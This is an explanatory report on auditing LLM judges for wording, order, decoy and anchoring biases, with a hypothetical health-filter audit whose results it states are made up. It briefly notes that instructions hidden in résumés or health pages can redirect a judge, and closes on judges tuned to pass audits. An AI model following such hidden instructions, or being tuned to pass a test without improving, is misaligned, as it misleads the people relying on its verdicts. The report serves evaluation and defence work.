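A judge can also change its verdict when an operator asks the same question in different words. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary instability, they sent each instruction twice unchanged and calculated

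agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical requests

The average loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Much of the loss on coherence came from having five possible ratings. The loss shrank to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low".

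Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording made no difference to the gap between groups. But a new wording can change many individual verdicts without favouring either group, so an operator who needs the right verdict on each page should measure changes in individual verdicts as well as the average gap.

Subtracting a judge's self-agreement on reworded questions from its self-agreement on identical ones can mislead when the judge is already unstable. Through a direct connection, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 100% of identical factual questions and 95.6% of reworded ones, a difference of 4.4 points. When it ran inside software for AI agents, the figures were 91.0% and 90.0%, so the measured effect of wording fell to 1 point even though the judge was less consistent on both measures. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less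 than 90% of the time.

They also withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark because of errors in its design. That version always listed the correct answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect. One instruction also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so the benchmark counted consistent judges as inconsistent.

Replacing the judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), replacing the smallest of four Qwen3 models with the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one test set but left it at about 77–78% on another. Successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models brought no reliable gains, and the newest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. An operator who updates a judge therefore has to repeat the audit before comparing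 new scores with old ones.

Software that reads a judge's output can also affect the result. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and in some pairs accuracy rose by about 30 points. But when the program could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A and did not count how often this happened. The rise could therefore have come from the debate or from fewer unreadable verdicts in later rounds.

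### What this means for decoy and anchoring tests

The scheduling error could easily occur in a decoy test. Suppose a program cycles through a list of 12 pairs of candidates and a list of the six possible orders of target, competitor and decoy, advancing both by one on each trial. Because 6 divides 12, each pair always appears in the same order, and a position effect can look like a strong decoy effect for some pairs and no decoy effect for others. Running every pair in all six orders, as Valkanova and Yordanov did, prevents this. In an anchoring test, each answer must likewise appear with both high and low earlier scores.

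Audits of AI judges can also use placebos, as psychology experiments do. A longer list may change a judge's choices, so a decoy test should include lists whose third option is not inferior in the way a decoy is. For anchoring, Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest replacing the earlier score with an irrelevant number, which serves as the placebo. If the placebo shifts the verdict as much as the decoy or the score does, the result is not evidence of the bias under test.

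Reports of negative results should state how large an effect the data can rule out. An equivalence test could show whether Valkanova and Yordanov's data rule out a benefit large enough to matter from their warning about decoys. Planting an effect of that size would show whether six jobs were enough to detect it.

The example of the three nurses would make a poor disguised test because its mirrored numbers and single inferior candidate are typical of published decoy experiments. A model may have learned the expected answer along with the example. Familiarity with an experiment can hide a bias, as may have happened in Jev's answers to the famous probability problem, or create one, as may have happened in the digital twins' organ-donation task.

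Writing new examples removes the exact wording a model may have seen. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on 220 scenarios written by psychologists. The models' answers were consistent with a cognitive bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. But an example's structure can still be recognisable after its names and numbers change, and Gao and Kreiss's experiments suggest that structure alone may affect the answer. An auditor can test a famous example alongside a rewritten one with the same logic, then hide the same comparison among options that vary in ordinary ways, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with race. If the effect appears only in the famous version, it is a poor guide to how the judge will treat real pages or applicants.

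## A worked audit of a health-information filter before deployment

Suppose a health website wants an LLM judge to rate the credibility of web pages from 1 to 5 and to hide every page rated below 3. It plans to give the judge three search results at a time, along with an older classifier's score for each page and the judge's own ratings from earlier in the session. This proposed audit combines published methods, but nobody has run it as a whole, and its results are made up.

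### What to measure and what counts as a pass

The auditor first writes down what a rating should depend on, which here is how well clinicians think a page's claims match the medical evidence and how well the page supports those claims with sources. The rating should not change with the other pages in the list, their order, the judge's earlier ratings, or an old score that the auditor has drawn at random.

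The auditor then publishes the hypotheses, pass rules and analysis code before the first measurement, as Rajput and colleagues did for Jev. The main rule is that no irrelevant feature may shift the average rating by 0.1 points or more.

That limit should depend on how much harm a shift would do. Suppose the judge rates 40% of misleading pages at 2, one point below the cutoff for staying visible. An average rise of 0.1 means about one rating in ten goes up by a point. If rises are equally common at every rating, about 4% of misleading pages would move from 2 to 3 and stay visible. A website that considers 4% too many needs a tighter limit and a larger audit.

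### Writing the page sets

Each page set has four newly written pages about one health question:

- The target cites good sources but overstates what they show, and clinicians agree that the filter should hide it.
- The competitor makes careful claims but cites few sources, and clinicians agree that it should stay visible.
- The decoy overstates more than the target and cites fewer sources, though still more than the competitor.
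- The neutral page is about halfway between the target and the competitor in both respects.

This makes it a decoy in the strict sense, unlike the obviously false pages in Liu and He's experiment. The neutral page replaces the decoy in the comparison lists, so the lists stay the same length. If the decoy raises the target's rating, an extra run with an equally bad page on another subject would help show whether any bad page has this effect.

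A language model other than the judge can draft the pages, but at least two clinicians should check each one without knowing its intended role. The auditor also has the judge rate each page on its own. If the decoys don't score lower than the targets on average, the judge does not treat them as inferior, and the decoy test is invalid.

### Crossing the conditions

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
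| Third page | Decoy, or neutral page |
| Order of the three pages | All six |
| Old score shown for the target | None, 2, or 4 |
| Earlier ratings in the session | None, after mostly sound pages, or after mostly misleading pages |

Every page set appears in every combination, which takes 2 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 108 prompts. This prevents a scheduling error from giving one kind of page a better position or a higher old score. The session history is identical for the decoy and the neutral page, so earlier ratings cannot cause a difference between them, as they could in the medical experiment.

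The analysis estimates the decoy effect separately with and without session memory, because an overall average could hide a rise in one case and a fall in the other.

### How many page sets the audit needs

For each page set, the auditor subtracts the target's average rating beside the neutral page from its average rating beside the decoy. This gives one difference per set. Suppose that a pilot finds a standard deviation of 0.6 points among these differences. The number of sets needed to detect a shift of 0.2 is

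n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 / 0.2)² ≈ 71

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real.

Showing that the shift is smaller than 0.1 takes an equivalence test, for which the number of sets is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.6 / 0.1)² ≈ 309

The 1.645 sets the width of the 90% interval. The 1.282 accounts for the risk that an unbiased judge fails by chance, which is 10% at each end of the interval with 80% power. An audit with 71 sets could never pass this test, because its interval would extend 0.117 points on either side of the estimate.

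For two reasons, 309 sets may be too few. First, that number assumes the true shift is exactly zero. If the true shift is a harmless 0.05, reaching the same power takes about 890 sets. Second, it covers only one test, and this judge has to pass three, one each for the decoy, the old score and the session history. If the tests' errors are independent, an unbiased judge would pass all three only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 428 sets, so the example uses 430.

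Each set should also cover a different health question. If every question is shared by three sets whose differences have a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many sets, or 602 instead of 430.

### Why more runs cannot replace more pages

Repeating a prompt reduces only the run-to-run part of the variation in these differences. Let the variance of 0.36 (the square of 0.6) consist of 0.25 from real differences between page sets and 0.11 from run-to-run variation. With n sets and m runs of each, the standard error of the average shift is

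√[(0.25 + 0.11/m) / n]

The medical experiment had four targets per question and ran each prompt 45 times. With these variances, four sets with 45 runs each give a standard error of 0.25, and even unlimited runs on those sets could not bring it below that. Spreading the 180 comparisons over 180 different sets would reduce it to 0.045. Wrongly treating the 180 repeated runs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.04.

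### Checking the audit itself

An audit needs items with known answers. The auditor includes 150 null trials, each with two identical copies of a page. Clinicians also approve 200 dangerous edits as test items for construct sensitivity, such as changing "ask your doctor before stopping these tablets" to "you can safely stop these tablets". They approve another 200 harmless edits to layout or word order to test invariance.

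To check the analysis, someone outside the team secretly plants a bias in a copy of the results. They take a random fifth of the ratings the target received when shown with the decoy and raise each by one point. The analysts, who don't know which copy is which, should find a decoy effect about 0.2 points larger in the altered copy.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose another test to use before deployment. They damage the input in increasing steps and reject the judge if its accuracy doesn't fall. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets but on only 49 of 138 classification tasks that used tables of numbers. On the other tasks, the model may have been relying on something other than the numbers. But it also tended to be less accurate on those tasks even with undamaged data, so it may have had little accuracy to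 lose.

To test the health filter, the auditor could remove a growing share of each page's medical content while keeping its headings and layout. If the judge still separates misleading pages from sound ones equally well after most of that content is removed, it is probably relying on the site's style.

### Reading the results

In the made-up results below, brackets show 90% confidence intervals. For percentages, the less favourable end of the interval must meet the rule. For identical pages, the upper bound on the error rate must be below 5%.

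| Test | Pass rule | Three pages together | Each page alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy instead of neutral page | Within ±0.10 | +0.17 (0.12 to 0.22) | No other page shown |
| Old score of 4 instead of 2 | Within ±0.10 | +0.34 (0.29 to 0.39) | No old score shown |
| Misleading instead of sound pages earlier | Within ±0.10 | +0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | No history shown |
| Identical pages rated differently | Below 5% | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 |
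| Rating falls after a dangerous edit | At least 75% | 86% | 84% |
| Rating changes after a harmless edit | At most 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Misleading pages hidden | At least 80% | 88% beside neutral page, 81% beside decoy | 87% |
| Sound pages hidden | At most 12% | 6% | 8% |

The website should not deploy the filter as planned. The decoy and the old score each shift ratings by more than the limit, and both intervals lie entirely above it. Beside a decoy, the judge hides 81% of misleading pages, but the interval extends down to about 78%, so it also fails the rule for hiding misleading pages. The effect of earlier pages is undecided because its interval crosses 0.10. Testing more page sets could settle that question, but it would not change the recommendation because the filter has already failed the other tests.

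Suppose the decoy still raised the target's rating by 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) in the trials without old scores or session history. Removing both would then not be enough for the judge to pass.

The judge passes all the remaining tests when it rates each page alone, so the provisional decision is to deploy it in that form. If it had lowered its rating after only 55% of the dangerous edits, the right decision would have been to reject it, because rating pages separately cannot make a judge detect dangerous advice. Deploying it as planned would have required a pass in every row of the third column.

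### Retesting the remedy

The website should test any remedy it chooses on pages that weren't used to choose it. Suppose it tries five useless warnings on 71 page sets, and the estimated effects have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.07 points. On average, the best of the five will appear to reduce the bias by about 0.08 points through luck alone.

The retest must repeat the tests for bias, accuracy and construct sensitivity. If the fix is a warning and the judge still sees the pages together, the retest must include the full set of decoy comparisons. If the judge sees each page alone, the bias test mostly checks that the software sends one page at a time, with no old scores or history. In that case accuracy needs more attention, because scoring options separately made Jev less accurate.

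The number of pages needed depends on how much accuracy the website is willing to lose. If the two procedures are equally accurate overall, but only one of them is right on 6% of pages, it takes about 150 pages to show that the loss is under 5 percentage points and about 930 to show that it is under 2. The new dangerous edits should cover different medical topics and kinds of danger, so that the judge can't pass by reacting to familiar phrases.

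### The nearest real case

The closest published example of such an audit is for hiring. In November 2026, *Can AI Judge You?* tested whether four open models were ready to screen résumés for 14 jobs in India, including software engineer, hospital manager and surgeon. For each job, the researchers had GPT-5.6 write one résumé that met all the requirements. They then made 14 variants of it by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones, which gave 210 résumés across all jobs. Each model evaluated each résumé 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

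They compared six ways of asking for a judgment: pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The table shows how many of the 14 jobs had a lower result after they removed three required qualifications.

| Model | Score out of 100 fell | Shortlisted less often |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 12 |
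| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 11 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 2 |

MiniMax lowered its average score for a software engineer's résumé from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé was weakened, but still shortlisted it every time. A health filter could likewise lower a dangerous page's rating without hiding the page, so an audit must check both the ratings and what the filter hides. But the comparison somewhat favors the 100-point scale, because it counts even a tiny fall in the average. The researchers also found that the score that best matched a model's own pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a cut-off chosen for one judge may not suit another.

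Order had a strong effect when the models compared résumés. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last.

The results for names are less reassuring than the paper's summary, which reports little or no bias in any model. The researchers found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's protected castes and other surnames. But in a test with names associated with five racial or ethnic groups, Nemotron showed 29 significant differences between groups, while the other three models showed none.

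The human checks can help the auditor plan how many page sets to write. Experts compared original and edited résumés, and 79.6% of their 186 judgments agreed with the intended order. If a fifth of the health filter's page sets fail a similar check, the auditor has to write about 540 to end up with 430.

The hiring audit has the same weakness as the medical experiment, since 16,800 evaluations of 14 original résumés and their variants show little about other résumés. It also did not test decoys, earlier scores or session memory. In the audit, marking a candidate's text as evidence made most of the models less likely to follow instructions hidden in résumés. Health pages can also contain hidden instructions, so a full security test should accompany the bias audit.

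### Who should audit, and with what access

The website can run the pilot itself, but an outside team should run the audit used to decide on deployment. The team needs a statistician, clinicians and someone who understands the filter's software. It must be able to run pages through the complete system, with the same prompt and settings as in live use, and to switch the old scores and session memory on and off. It also needs a sample of real search results to check that the new pages resemble those the filter will process.

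Whether auditors also need access to the model's internal calculations depends on what they are trying to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and how much of the audited model they could see. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, but access to internal calculations was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input.

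These two experiments used small, purpose-built classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to language models. Still, the decoy test resembles the first task because it compares average outputs under two conditions. The website would probably do better to spend its money on more page sets than on access to the model's internals. To reduce the risk of substituted answers, the auditors should send the prompts to the model themselves instead of accepting a file of ratings from the company. They should also compare some results with logs from the live system.

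### What to publish and when to retest

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of who ran an audit and under what conditions. The summary has six parts, and the auditor should justify the choices made in each and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The table shows the reports' average scores beside what an audit card for the health filter could contain.

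| Part | Entry for the health filter | Average score in 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' medical and statistical expertise and past audits | 0.75 |
| What | The model version, prompt, cut-off and planned use, and the changes that would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | Page sets, conditions, pass rules and all results, including failures | 1.15 |
| Access | What the auditors could see and change, and their time and budget | 0.35 |
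| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and whether the website could stop publication | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

The reports were weakest on access and integrity, which readers need to know about to judge whether the auditors were free to find problems. The scores measure how fully each report described its audit, not how good the audit was.

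*Can AI Judge You?* treats readiness as a property of the whole system, so a change to the model, prompt, form of judgment or screening rules can invalidate an earlier result. For the health filter, this list of changes should also include a new old-score classifier, a different number of pages per prompt, and expansion to another language or medical field. A yearly retest would help catch changes that nobody reported, such as an update by the model's supplier.

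### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor New York City's Local Law 144 specifically requires tests for decoy effects or anchoring. The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A general filter of public health pages does not closely resemble any of these, though a filter built into a medical device might be treated differently.

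The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

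Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This wording covers more than social bias, but the duty is part of the Act's rules on training and test data, so it is doubtful that it covers a shift caused by the other pages in a prompt. The 2026 amendment also allows companies, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in other AI systems, but states that they are not obliged to.

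New York City's Local Law 144 applies only to automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer using such a tool must have had it audited for bias within the past year, make information about the audit public and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). According to DCWP slides, the business that uses or develops the tool cannot carry out the audit.

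New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* requires audits to calculate selection or scoring rates for each sex and racial or ethnic category, and the ratios between them. If a tool selects 40% of one group and 50% of the most-selected group, the first group's impact ratio is 0.8. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one kind of bias. A tool with a large decoy effect could still have a perfect ratio of 1 if decoys helped candidates from every group equally often.

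The law's requirements were unchanged in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also noted gaps in enforcement. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may become stricter, since the law firm WilmerHale told businesses in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

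### Cost, coverage and audits as targets

The main cost of the audit is clinicians' time. The 430 page sets need 46,440 prompts. If each page is 2,000 tokens long and a session history makes a prompt four times as long, the prompts total about 840 million tokens, which would cost $840 at an assumed price of $1 per million. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes checking every page of 540 sets, they need 720 hours in total, which would cost $57,600 at $80 an hour. A small website may not be able to afford this.

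Auditing in stages can save much of the money. The auditor can reject a judge with a large bias after the first 71 sets, provided the audit plan sets the rule for stopping early. In the example, the old score's effect of 0.34 would be unmistakable by then. The website could also start by judging each page alone, which removes the need for decoy comparisons, but it would still have to test accuracy and dangerous edits. Several websites that use the same judge could share the cost of the pages, but each would have to test its own prompt and cut-off.

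Narrow coverage is a harder problem. A pass applies only to the kinds of pages and changes tested, and an unfamiliar kind of page may shift the judge's ratings in unexpected ways. If the judge rates several pages at once, the website can look for such effects by having it re-rate a random sample of live pages individually. Any systematic difference between the two sets of ratings would indicate an influence from the surrounding text, even if the cause was unknown. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.6, a sample of 1,000 independent pages would give a standard error of about 0.02, enough to detect an average shift of 0.1. This check would miss errors that the judge makes both when it rates a page alone and when it rates it with others.

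A company can also tune a judge to pass an audit without making the judge better, or publish only the audits that the judge passes. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers' websites that found only 14 audit reports under Local Law 144. Most of the reports showed no bias by a common federal rule of thumb, although forthcoming research suggested that many automated hiring tools would fail it. The researchers concluded that employers were probably withholding unfavourable audits, since publishing evidence of discrimination could attract lawsuits.

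If the auditors register the audit before it starts, readers can tell when a result is missing. The auditors can publish the method, all the results and a few example pages, but keep the other pages private and write new ones for each round. They can also run an updated judge on both the old and new pages. If it does much better on the old pages and clinicians find the two sets equally difficult, the developer has probably tuned it to the test.
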